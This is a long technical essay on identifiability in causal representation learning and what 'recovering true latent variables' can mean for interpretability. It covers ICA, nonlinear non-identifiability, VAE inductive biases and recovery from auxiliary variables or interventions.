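# Recovering the True Latent Causal Variables as a Goal for Interpretability

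## Latent variables, features and what recovery means

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into a series of long lists of numbers, one per layer. Each list is a representation of the input. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but does not require any particular number to stand for something a person would recognise. So a researcher who claims that the seventh number in the third layer tracks the writer's anger needs to explain why this is a fact about the writing or the network, and not an accident of one training run.

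One demanding goal proposed for interpretability is to recover the latent causal variables. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that presumably helped produce what people observe. Under this proposal, interpretation succeeds when the numbers in a representation match such variables one for one and no equally good solution contradicts the match. The idea comes from causal representation learning, which studies how to learn causal variables and their relations from raw observations such as pixels or text. However, people use "recovery" for several quite different achievements, and the dispute over the goal is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

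### The generative picture

Suppose the wording of each customer review on a shop's website has two causes. The first is sentiment, s, which is higher for unhappier customers. The second is topic, t, which is high for reviews about the product and low for reviews about its delivery. Real reviews have many more causes (length, dialect, whether the customer was typing on a phone), but two are enough for most purposes.

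The shop does not observe s or t. It observes the text, x. The usual story about such data, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tell for images and videos, has two steps: a draw of the latent variables z = (s, t), and then an observation that follows from them. If no further noise enters, the second step is a function,

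x = g(z),

and g goes by the name of mixing function, since any word of the review may depend on both causes at once. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds two conditions. The latent variables are few compared with the observed numbers, and g never sends two different settings of the causes to the same observation. Without the second condition the job would be hopeless. If a furious review of a toaster and a mild review of a courier could come out word for word the same, no method could tell which pair of causes lay behind the text.

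An encoder f, in practice a neural network, maps the text back to a list of numbers. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery through the combined function h = f ∘ g, which maps the true causes to the learned numbers. Recovery would be perfect if h returned (s, t) unchanged, but the definition doesn't require this, because a learner without labels cannot determine whether sentiment should come first or second in the list, or whether its scale should run to 1 or to 100. The definition instead names a class of permitted changes, and an encoder identifies the latent variables up to that class when h belongs to it. How much this guarantees depends on how wide the class is.

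The true z is unknown for ordinary text, but researchers can generate text for which they know it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar that let them control four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain). They therefore knew the true z for every sentence and could choose how strongly two concepts were correlated.

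### What makes a variable causal

Many hidden quantities summarise data without being causes in any interesting sense. A variable counts as causal only if it could in principle be set to a new value while the system's other mechanisms stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) derives this from the principle of independent causal mechanisms and illustrates it with weather stations. Altitude affects temperature in much the same way in Austria and Switzerland, even though the two countries have different spreads of altitude, so that part of the description carries over from one country to the other. If the data are described backwards, with altitude as a function of temperature, no part carries over in this way.

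Now suppose that customers who write about the product tend to be unhappier than those who write about delivery. Two assignments express this:

t := ε₁

s := 0.5t + ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are independent outside influences. Suppose the shop sends every customer a voucher generous enough to put them all in the same mild good mood. Then s := −1 replaces the second line, while the first line and g, which turns a mood and a subject into English words, stay the same. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, work through the same operation on a system of four variables. The intervention cuts a variable off from its own causes, and the new value affects whatever depends on it. They also explain why one intervenes on the latent variables and not on the data. Changing a single pixel of an image is not meaningful outside toy problems,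 and changing a single letter of a review is hardly more so.

Independent mechanisms do not imply independent variables. In the two assignments above, s and t are correlated, yet the voucher changes one without changing the other. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of forks and knives, which tend to appear in the same pictures, though we would want a representation to separate them.

### Features, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

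People who study trained language models talk more about features than about latent variables. Many neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, respond to several unrelated concepts, although an early hope was that each would respond to only one. Researchers therefore turned to other units, most often directions in the space of a layer's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). To measure how strongly the feature along a direction is present, they add up these values with chosen weights. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the common working assumption that a layer's activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its own strength.

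Researchers define "feature" differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the word for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and is also causally relevant to it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for putting interpretability claims in causal terms, uses it to mean only a subspace, and requires further evidence to show that the subspace means anything. One advantage of the looser definition is that a subspace still counts as a feature if it turns out to have no clear meaning.

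Most claims about features rely on one of a few tools. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from a representation. If it succeeds, the property can be read from the representation. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs and observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, without labels. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the weights feature activations.

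### Useful, independent and identified

For now, we can ignore the link between topic and sentiment and treat s and t as independent, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. A customer asks for a refund whenever s + t exceeds 1.5. Unhappy customers want a refund if they write about the product, but mostly not if they write about the courier.

A network needs only one number, u = s + t, to predict refunds perfectly. Neither cause does as well alone, since each correlates with u at only 0.71. By any practical test u is an excellent feature, but it blends the two causes. An interpreter who saw many angry reviews among the highest-scoring ones might well label the direction "anger". That label would not explain why a calm customer who describes the product's defects at length scores just as high. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*,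 Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this distinction between the two traditions. Most representation learning starts from a task and learns the information that task requires. Causal representation learning adds a constraint meant to align the coordinates with underlying causes.

Perhaps the trouble is that u lumps things together, and a pair of statistically independent coordinates would separate them. It would not. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

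a = (s + t)/√2

b = (s − t)/√2

The covariance of a and b is half the difference between the variances of s and t, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so a and b are independent, and each again has mean 0 and variance 1. But each contains both causes. An unhappy review of a product, with s = 1 and t = 1, has a = 1.41 and b = 0. If the customer were happy instead, so that s = −1, the coordinates would be a = 0 and b = −1.41. Changing s alone therefore changes both coordinates. Worse, a model in which a and b are the real causes fits the reviews exactly as well as the model with s and t. Moran and Aragam give the general version for linear models with Gaussian causes, where any rotation leaves the fit unchanged, and Locatello and colleagues prove that the difficulty does not depend on the causes being Gaussian.

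An independent coordinate need not be useful either. The coordinate b is independent of a, and therefore of u, and so of every refund request the shop will receive.

Coordinates are identified when they are the same, up to order and scale, in every solution consistent with the evidence and the stated assumptions. One solution might list (s, t) and another (−2t, 3s), but none would contain a blend of s and t. The voucher is an example of the sort of evidence that could help. It changes s alone, so both a and b would change, which counts against the view that a and b are the separate causes. Whether coordinates are identified always depends on what has varied. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which the method they describe recovers neither sentiment nor topic separately if every change in the data affects both together.

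They care about identifiability because it keeps labels stable. If the coordinates are not identified, another equally good solution can spread one cause over several of them, so a name that fits coordinate 1 may fit nothing after the next training run. But even a stable name may not refer to a real cause. Agreement among all the solutions implies truth only if the truth is one of them, which requires the assumptions to hold.

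Identified coordinates need not be independent, useful for a given purpose, or interpretable. If topic and sentiment are correlated, any correct recovery of s and t will consist of two correlated numbers. An encoder might recover the customer's dialect without ambiguity and be no help with refunds. On interpretability, Moran and Aragam point to principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and gives results that are well defined but often obscure. Suppose that s and t in the reviews each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.5. Applied to the pair, the method returns a and b, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, and this answer is unique except for their signs. But a and b are still blends of s and t, because the directions of greatest variance need not line up with the causes of the reviews.

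The word "disentangled" has caused much confusion because it is used for two of these properties. Moran and Aragam report that in the older machine-learning literature it meant that the coordinates were independent. They adopt the later definition, which requires each coordinate to be an invertible function of one true variable, up to order. Locatello and colleagues, writing in the period between these definitions, saw no single accepted formal definition and worked from the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate. The variables a and b are perfectly disentangled under the older definition but completely entangled under the later one.

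If the causes s and t are dependent, no representation can satisfy both definitions. Applying one invertible function to s and another to t cannot remove the dependence, so a representation with independent coordinates must fail the newer test.

### Grades of recovery

We need to decide how wide a class of changes should count as harmless. To show the options, we split topic into two variables, keeping t for product versus delivery and adding p for how much the review discusses price.

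| Grade | What remains unknown | Coordinates that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | the order of the variables and the scale of each | 2t, −s, 5p |
| Block | any invertible mixing inside a group | 3s by itself; t + p and t − p as a pair |
| Linear | one invertible linear mixture of everything | s + t, s − t + p, t − 2p |

When people speak of recovering the true variables, they usually mean element-wise identifiability. Some theorems allow each recovered variable to differ from the true one by any invertible function, not just a change of units. A recovered sentiment variable could then have a distorted scale, but it would not be mixed with topic.

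Under block identifiability, an interpreter can tell which coordinates concern topic and which one concerns sentiment, but not which topic coordinate is about price. Li and colleagues describe this as weaker but often more realistic. Block identifiability neither implies nor follows from identifiability up to a linear mixture, because the mixing inside a block may be nonlinear and a linear mixture may combine coordinates from different blocks.

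Linear identifiability preserves all the information about the true variables, and a linear probe trained on enough labelled reviews can find the weighted sum of coordinates that equals s. But it doesn't guarantee that any single coordinate corresponds to one true variable. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) notes that the unknown matrix relating the learned coordinates to the true ones can still "mix up" the variables, and counts a model as disentangled only when that matrix does no more than reorder and rescale them. *DSReg* (2026) also treats linear recovery as the weaker notion and asks for each estimated variable to correspond to one true variable.

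Experimenters who know the true variables tend to report one of two scores. R² measures how well a linear probe predicts the true variables from all the coordinates together. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each coordinate with one true variable and averages the strengths of the correlations. For independent s and t and the rotated pair a and b, R² is 1 and the MCC is 0.71, because the recovery is linear but not element-wise. However, the MCC can be high even when the coordinates mix the true variables. The coordinates 2s + t and s + 2t score 0.89 when s and t are independent, and 0.99 when s and t correlate at 0.9, though the mixing is the same. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues derive the general result that the MCC approaches 1 as the true variables become highly correlated, even for an encoder that still mixes them. A high MCC is therefore good evidence of separate recovery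 only when one also knows how the true variables were related.

### The world's variables and the network's variables

So far "the true variables" has meant s and t, the causes of the reviews, but an interpreter may instead want the variables that the network computes with. The refund network doesn't need s and t separately, so it can compute u early on and discard b. If it does, it would be correct to say that the network decides by a blend of unhappiness and topic, but false to say that customers write as they do because of u. No method could then recover s and t from the later layers, because those layers no longer contain them.

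Conversely, a network may carry a readable trace of sentiment that no later computation depends on, and a probe would still find it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite experiments in which how easily a property could be extracted did not correspond to its importance to the model's task.

Both targets can be causal, but the interventions differ. Setting a customer's sentiment requires doing something to the customer, whereas a researcher with access to the model can set an activation by overwriting a number in the running program, and can repeat this many times. Mueller and colleagues draw a related contrast between fields. Causal representation learning tries to learn the true variables from scratch, while interpretability starts from a large trained network and looks for a simpler causal model of it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest thinking of that simpler model as the network's own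 learned version of how the data arise, which may differ from the real process because of the architecture or the course of training. How closely the learned version matches the real process in a particular network has to be tested, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### The question and the main positions

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should aim to recover the latent causal variables, of the world or of the network, in a form that the evidence fixes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues hold that interpretability claims need something like this, and that whoever makes one should say which quantity the evidence identifies and up to which changes. Some theorists are optimistic that recovery is possible, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) looks for conditions under which ordinary supervised training would already achieve it. Others stress that observations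 alone leave the variables undetermined, so any recovery rests on further assumptions, which may be false or impossible to check. Schölkopf and colleagues, who did much to define the programme, allow that full recovery "may often be unreasonable" and that the right variables may depend on the task. A more radical view denies that there is one correct set to recover, whether in the world or inside a network. Pragmatists, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, would judge an interpretation by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks, and do not think it has to wait for the true variables.

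## Why data alone do not determine the latent variables

Neither more reviews nor a better algorithm would distinguish the shop's two causes, s and t, from the blends a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2, because both pairs predict exactly the same reviews. Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many measurements. They found a solution for linear models, but it does not work for the nonlinear functions that neural networks learn.

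### Gaussian causes

Suppose the shop measures the harshness of each review, x₁, and its use of technical terms, x₂. Sentiment and topic, again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, produce the measurements linearly:

x₁ = 3s + t

x₂ = s + 2t

Rewriting the same equations in terms of a and b gives

x₁ = 2.83a + 1.41b

x₂ = 2.12a − 0.71b

Under both descriptions, x₁ has variance 10, x₂ has variance 5, and their covariance is 5. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so no statistic computed from the reviews can distinguish the two descriptions. They differ only in their predictions about interventions, since changing s alone changes both a and b.

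Rotation by any angle, not just 45 degrees, leaves the joint density of s and t unchanged, because the density depends only on s² + t², the squared distance from the centre, which rotation preserves. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. With ten causes and ten measurements, the mixing matrix contains 100 unknown numbers, but the data provide only 55 distinct variances and covariances. That leaves 45 numbers undetermined, which is how many it takes to specify a rotation of ten axes.

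### How non-Gaussian causes help

If s and t are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the reviews fill a square on a plot with s and t as axes. On a plot with a and b as axes, the same square stands on its corner, so a and b are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. A review with a at its maximum of 1.41 must have s = t = 1 and so b = 0, whereas a review with a = 0 can have b anywhere from −1.41 to 1.41. Assuming that the causes are independent therefore rules out a and b.

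Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this. It assumes that the observations are an unknown matrix times a list of independent sources, and it looks for coordinates that are independent again. For the 45-degree rotation, a short calculation shows why it works. Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the densities of s and t, and assume that both are smooth. If a and b were independent, the logarithm of their joint density would be a function of a plus a function of b, so differentiating it once by a and once by b would give zero. Carrying out the differentiation gives

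½ [ℓ₁″(s) − ℓ₂″(t)] = 0 for every s and t.

Since s and t vary freely, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Only a Gaussian has a log-density with a constant second derivative, so only Gaussian sources remain independent after the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this for any number of sources and any rotation. The data still cannot determine the order and scale of the sources. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), these results go back to theorems about the Gaussian distribution from the 1930s to the 1950s, and Gaussian sources are still the important exception. A single Gaussian source is not a problem, because the ambiguity arises only when there are at least two Gaussian sources to rotate together.

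An algorithm can search for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, because sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts. Excess kurtosis, a measure of the weight of a distribution's tails, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for the uniform s and −0.6 for a. Searching for the direction with excess kurtosis furthest from zero therefore finds s or t.

### Nonlinear mixing

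A linear function is not a realistic model of how mood and subject shape English prose. We now let the mixing function g be any smooth invertible function and ask whether independence is still enough to identify s and t.

Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not determine them, as Georges Darmois showed with a construction published in the early 1950s. The construction keeps the harshness x₁ as it is and replaces x₂ with its percentile among equally harsh reviews, so that a review scores 70 if it uses more technical terms than 70% of them. At every level of harshness, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The percentile is therefore independent of harshness, and the two numbers together still determine x₁ and x₂. By the test of independence, harshness then qualifies as one of the underlying causes. So would any other smooth score computed from x₁ and x₂, since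 the same construction gives it an independent partner. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) that the construction yields independent coordinates even when the true sources were dependent. Finding independent coordinates is therefore not evidence that independent causes exist or that the coordinates match them.

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) shows how to build families of such solutions, and that there are always infinitely many unless the mixing function is restricted. Gresele and colleagues give the formula for a particularly clear family, which turns each source into a Gaussian variable, rotates these variables together, and transforms the results back to the original distributions. Suppose s and t are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a review has s = 0.9 and t = 0.5.

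1. Replace each value by the point of a standard Gaussian that has the same share of the distribution below it. This gives 1.28 and 0.
2. Compute the two blends, the sum and the difference divided by √2. Both are 0.91.
3. Convert back to shares. About 82% of a standard Gaussian lies below 0.91, so the new coordinates are 0.82 and 0.82.

If s drops to 0.1 while t stays at 0.5, both new coordinates drop to 0.18. Over all reviews, the new coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as s and t were, yet both change when s changes. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify s and t, because the first step removes it and the last step restores it.

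Let m be the whole three-step map. If g produces the reviews from s and t, then g ∘ m⁻¹ produces the same reviews from the new pair, and it is as smooth and invertible as g. This substitution is not allowed in the linear model because m bends straight lines, so g ∘ m⁻¹ would no longer be a matrix. Linear ICA's guarantee therefore needs both the non-Gaussian assumption and the restriction to linear g.

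Replacing the independence assumption with some other fixed distribution does not make the latent variables unique. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, extend the non-uniqueness result to correlated latent variables. All these arguments assume that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution and that no other information is available. Time order, interventions, side information about each observation, or a narrower class of mixing functions can restore uniqueness.

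### Remixing an autoencoder

The same freedom exists inside a neural network. An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an input x into a short code, and a decoder d, which tries to rebuild x from the code. Take any invertible map m and insert it between the two, followed at once by its inverse:

d(f(x)) = d(m⁻¹(m(f(x))))

If we add m as the last step of the encoder and m⁻¹ as the first step of the decoder, the new pair reconstructs every input exactly as well as the old one, but its code is a scrambled version of the old code. This works even if m does not preserve the distribution.

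*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates this with photographs of faces. In an ideal code, one number gives the angle of the head, another the brightness of the skin and the last the length of the hair. After a rotation, the first number becomes 0.75 times the angle plus 0.25 times the brightness plus 0.61 times the hair length, and the other two are similar mixtures. The decoder still receives the same information, but someone who varies the first number to see what it means will see the head turn, the skin lighten and the hair grow together.

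Most work on disentanglement has used the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a small Gaussian cloud of codes for each input, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw from that cloud. A penalty during training pulls the clouds towards a standard Gaussian. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, in the hope of separating the factors. The penalty excludes many choices of m, because most maps would distort the standard Gaussian, but it doesn't exclude rotations. Rolínek and colleagues prove that a rotation changes neither the likelihood of the data nor the usual approximation to it that VAEs maximise, so long as the clouds may take any shape.

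### The 2019 experiments

Despite these arguments, several groups reported in the late 2010s that VAE variants separated factors such as shape, size and position without labels. A 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues changed how the field regarded such reports.

Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent latent variables that have a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof uses the Gaussian construction described above. A representation that is perfectly disentangled relative to one model of the data is therefore completely entangled relative to another model that generates the same data. The new part was the explicit construction of a fully entangled alternative model. They did not present the result as a surprise to specialists in ICA or causality.

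A theorem about arbitrary data does not show how well particular methods work on particular data, so the researchers also trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods, all VAE variants, with six strengths of each method's extra penalty, seven image data sets and 50 seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights of a training run). The images were simple ones of flat shapes, cars, toys and coloured solids, some with noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background. Because the true factors were known, the researchers could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

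The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky seed with a badly chosen penalty often beat an unlucky seed with a good one.

Lucky runs are also hard to recognise. Locatello and colleagues checked whether label-free quantities, such as the reconstruction error or the training objective, tracked disentanglement, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing settings where labels existed and reusing them elsewhere. With a new seed but the same data set and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed as well. For someone interpreting a model, this is a more serious problem than the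 theorem, because even if one of fifty runs has found the true factors, nobody can tell which one without already knowing them.

People normally use the mean of each distribution as the representation, but several of the methods penalise dependence between the coordinates of random draws from it. As the penalty grew, the coordinates of the draws became less correlated, while for most methods the coordinates of the means became more correlated.

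Finally, the study tested a common argument for disentanglement, that models trained on disentangled representations need fewer labelled examples. It compared the accuracy of classifiers trained on 100 labelled examples with that of classifiers trained on 10,000. The difference in accuracy was not reliably smaller for representations with higher disentanglement scores. I would not conclude much from this about the value of recovering the true latent variables, and neither did Locatello and colleagues, who noted that their models rarely disentangled well and that they had not tested interpretability or fairness.

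The main conclusions have held up. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. Doubts about whether disentanglement is useful have softened somewhat. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points to work in which it helped with fair classification and with data from real robots. Researchers now put less effort into inventing penalties and more into finding assumptions that make the answer unique. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) still starts from the impossibility theorem, and lists proofs of recovery for mixing functions that preserve angles or local distances. Checking the results also remains difficult, because unsupervised methods typically still need the true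 factors for validation, as *What We Don't C* (2025) notes.

### Biases that favour one solution

On the standard benchmarks, the coordinates a β-VAE learns often line up with the true factors. If rotating the latent space had no effect on the training objective, the model should end up at an arbitrary angle and this should almost never happen. Defenders of unsupervised learning argue that the theorem does not distinguish between equivalent models, but that training a real architecture makes some of them more likely than others.

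Rolínek and colleagues traced the preference to a shortcut in the encoder. To keep the computation simple, the encoder outputs a variance for every coordinate of each input's cloud but no covariances. Suppose good reconstruction requires a cloud with variance 0.01 in s and 0.25 in t. The encoder can describe this cloud because it is an ellipse aligned with the axes. In the coordinates a and b, the same ellipse is tilted, with variance 0.13 in each and a covariance of −0.12. The encoder cannot express the covariance, so it has to use a different cloud that gives a worse value of the training objective. The shortcut therefore makes some rotations better than others, though nobody introduced it for that purpose.

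If both variances had been 0.1, the cloud would have been a circle, and rotating it would not have changed the objective. Kumar and Poole show that, with a standard Gaussian over the codes and clouds of this restricted kind, reordering the latent variables and flipping their signs are the only changes that leave the objective the same when all the variances differ. To test this, they trained many VAEs on 4,000 points generated from two latent variables and measured the angle between the true variables and the learned ones. The runs that reached better values of the objective converged on a single angle.

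An architecture can make the solution unique without making it correct. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proves that a linear VAE with a simplified objective finds the same axes as principal component analysis. For x₁ = 3s + t and x₂ = s + 2t, those axes give 0.85s + 0.53t and 0.53s − 0.85t, up to scale, so every well-trained run would return these mixtures instead of s and t.

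On this account, β-VAEs did well on the benchmarks because the true factors in those data sets happen to coincide with the directions of greatest local variation. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by slightly altering every image in two standard data sets, which left the generating factors intact but shifted the local directions of variation. The disentanglement scores of the leading VAE methods dropped drastically, while a non-VAE method that used the time order of the observations did as well as before.

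The reply therefore shows that the theorem does not mean unsupervised training must always fail. It gives no reason to trust the learned coordinates on new data, because that would require knowing that the true factors match the architecture's inductive bias. It also does not account for the differences between random seeds. Kumar and Poole state that their result does not contradict the 2019 findings, since it concerns the optimum of the objective, which actual runs may not reach. They also mention finite data and metrics that are sensitive to harmless rescalings as possible causes of those findings.

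### A mistaken theorem

It is easy to make an assumption without noticing. In 2021, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan published a theorem that seemed to allow recovery of the latent variables from unlabelled data, without assuming that the variables are independent or that the mixing function is more than continuous. Its main condition was independent support, which means that any value one variable can take may occur together with any values the others can take. Sentiment and topic satisfy it if furious and delighted reviews exist for every topic, however unequal their numbers. According to the theorem, among representations that carry the same information and have bounded values, the one with independent support is unique up to reordering the coordinates and applying a separate invertible function to each.

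Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, noticed that this clashed with the 1999 result and used the same theory to construct a counterexample. It starts with two variables spread evenly over a square that runs from −1 to 1 on each side. A map leaves every point outside a central circle of radius 0.9 where it is, and rotates each point inside by an angle that is zero at the circle and grows towards the centre. The map is continuous and invertible, and the points still fill the same square, so all of the theorem's conditions hold.

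But the rotation mixes the coordinates. At the rate used in the note's illustration, the point (0.5, 0) moves to about (0.07, −0.50), which shifts almost all of its magnitude from the first coordinate to the second. The point (0.1, 0) moves to about (−0.10, −0.03), which keeps most of its magnitude in the first. No relabelling or rescaling of the axes can undo both changes. The distribution also remains even, so the theorem would still fail if it required full independence.

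Wang and Jordan accepted the point and, in a revised version, added an assumption that restricts how two competing representations may relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues observe that such conditions usually concern the process that generated the data, such as the form of the mixing function. They add that it is unclear what this assumption means for that process or whether anyone could test it. A shop could look for delighted reviews about late deliveries, but it has no comparable way to check whether its representation relates in the required way to others it has not considered.

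## What extra evidence makes recovery possible, and a test on a real system

The shop needs more than the reviews alone to recover s and t rather than a blend of them. It could record when each review arrived, experiment on its customers, collect a second record of each purchase, or find reason to believe that moods and subjects shape text in some restricted way. Theorists have proved that each kind of evidence can make recovery possible, but the conditions are demanding and each result has cases in which it fails.

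### A variable that shifts the causes

Suppose the shop notes the week in which each review arrives. In an ordinary week, s and t are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. During a postal strike, moods vary more widely, and the variance of s rises to 4. In the week of a product launch, the variance of t rises to 4 instead. The covariance of the blends a and b is half the difference between the variances of s and t. The blends are independent in the ordinary week, but their covariance is 1.5 during the strike and −1.5 during the launch. If the causes are independent in every week, a and b cannot be the causes.

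The week is an auxiliary variable. The shop observes it alongside the reviews, and it changes the distribution of the causes but not the mixing function. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, set out a general framework in which the auxiliary variable may be a time index, the recent history of a series or any other available information. Their algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable is random. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, applied this idea to a VAE, called the identifiable VAE, whose assumed distribution of latent variables depends on the auxiliary variable.

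They assume that the latent variables are independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and that each follows a distribution from the exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussian. Different causes must again produce different observations (the mixing function must be injective), and any noise must be additive and independent of the causes. The conditions must also differ enough: with n latent variables and k changing parameters for each, the theorem requires nk + 1 conditions whose parameter changes are linearly independent. The shop has two causes, each with one changing variance, so three weeks are enough. Ten causes with changing means and variances would require 21 conditions.

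The proof compares two models that both fit every week's reviews. One has the true causes s and t, and the other has rival causes s′ and t′ with its own mixing function and variances. Khemakhem and colleagues first remove the noise. Both models add the same noise, and a Fourier transform turns this addition into multiplication by a common factor, which cancels. The noiseless distributions must therefore agree too. The rest of the argument, for the shop's three weeks, is as follows.

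1. The log-density of a review x in week u is

   log p(x | u) = log p(s | u) + log p(t | u) + J(x),

   where J(x) measures how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes space near x. J depends on the mixing function but not on the week.

2. Subtract the ordinary week from the strike week. J cancels, and so does the term for t, whose distribution is the same in both weeks:

   log p(x | strike) − log p(x | ordinary) = 0.375s² − 0.69.

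   The launch week gives 0.375t² − 0.69 in the same way.

3. The left-hand side is a fact about the reviews, so the rival model must give the same value. Its own subtraction produces a weighted sum of s′² and t′² plus a constant. Equating the two and rescaling gives

   s² = As′² + Bt′² + C,

   and a similar equation for t². Both unknown mixing functions have now disappeared, and only a linear relation between squares remains.

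4. Differentiate this equation by s′ and by t′. Wherever s = 0, the derivatives of the left-hand side are zero, so As′ = 0 and Bt′ = 0. If neither A nor B were zero, s = 0 would hold at a single point of the rival's plane. But s = 0 holds along a whole curve, because the two descriptions match smoothly and one to one. So A or B is zero, and s depends on only one of the rival's causes.

The same argument applies to t, so here the rival can differ from the truth only in order, sign and scale. The general theorem establishes element-wise identifiability, which means that each recovered variable may also differ from the true one by its own invertible function.

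Step 4 works because a square has a turning point. Suppose instead that the strike raises the mean of s by 1, the launch raises the mean of t by 1, and no variance changes. The subtraction then gives s − 0.5, and step 3 gives s = As′ + Bt′ + C, which has no turning point. The blends a and b fit these data perfectly, because their means both rise by 0.71 during the strike but they stay independent with variance 1 in every week. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when latent variables are Gaussian and only their means change, linear identifiability is the best possible result.

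A second gap, which matters more for text, is that the theorem does not cover discrete observations such as words. The published version of the paper claimed to extend it to them, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case.

On simulated data with five latent variables and 40 conditions of 1,000 observations each, the identifiable VAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed. An older method learns by classifying which condition each observation came from. In the same experiments, when one observed variable was enough to identify the condition, its classifier became accurate without separating the latent variables. The method's theory assumes that classifying well requires learning the full densities, which is true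 only with unlimited data.

### Interventions

Auxiliary variables help even if nobody knows which cause they affect, but the theorem requires the causes to be independent in each condition. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, let the causes depend on one another in any way. They instead assume that the mixing function is an injective polynomial, and they use data from interventions.

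The polynomial assumption removes most of the ambiguity before any intervention takes place. Suppose there is a single cause z, and the true mixing function and the learned decoder are both quadratic. The decoder must use the learned number ẑ to reproduce observations that contain no power of z above the second. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a linear function of z. With several causes, the same reasoning shows that the learned variables must be a linear mixture of the true ones plus a shift. The proof needs enough observed numbers to distinguish the polynomial's terms, which means at least 56 for five causes and a cubic polynomial.

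Now the shop sends out its voucher, which sets s to −1. The learner must find a coordinate es + ct + b, where e, c and b are unknown numbers, that stays constant over all the voucher reviews. Since s is fixed and t still varies, c must be 0, so the coordinate depends only on s. With one such intervention per cause, every cause is identified up to order, shift and scale. The learner needs to know which reviews followed a voucher, but not that the voucher acts on mood or what mood it produces.

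This result depends on several conditions. If only customers who complained about the courier received vouchers, t would not vary either, and c could take any value. Most real vouchers also improve moods without making them identical. For such imperfect interventions, Ahuja and colleagues prove a weaker result: if the intervention at least stops the affected variable's range from depending on the values of its causes, the recovered variable may remain mixed with a few others, but not with all of them. If the mixing function is smooth and invertible but not polynomial, researchers need many interventions per cause instead of one, each fixing the cause at a different value, and recovery is only approximate.

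The voucher proof requires only a set of observations that share one value of one cause, and it uses nothing specifically causal. An intervention is a dependable way to obtain such a set, but Ahuja and colleagues note that a researcher can sometimes pick one out of ordinary data, for example all the images with the same background colour.

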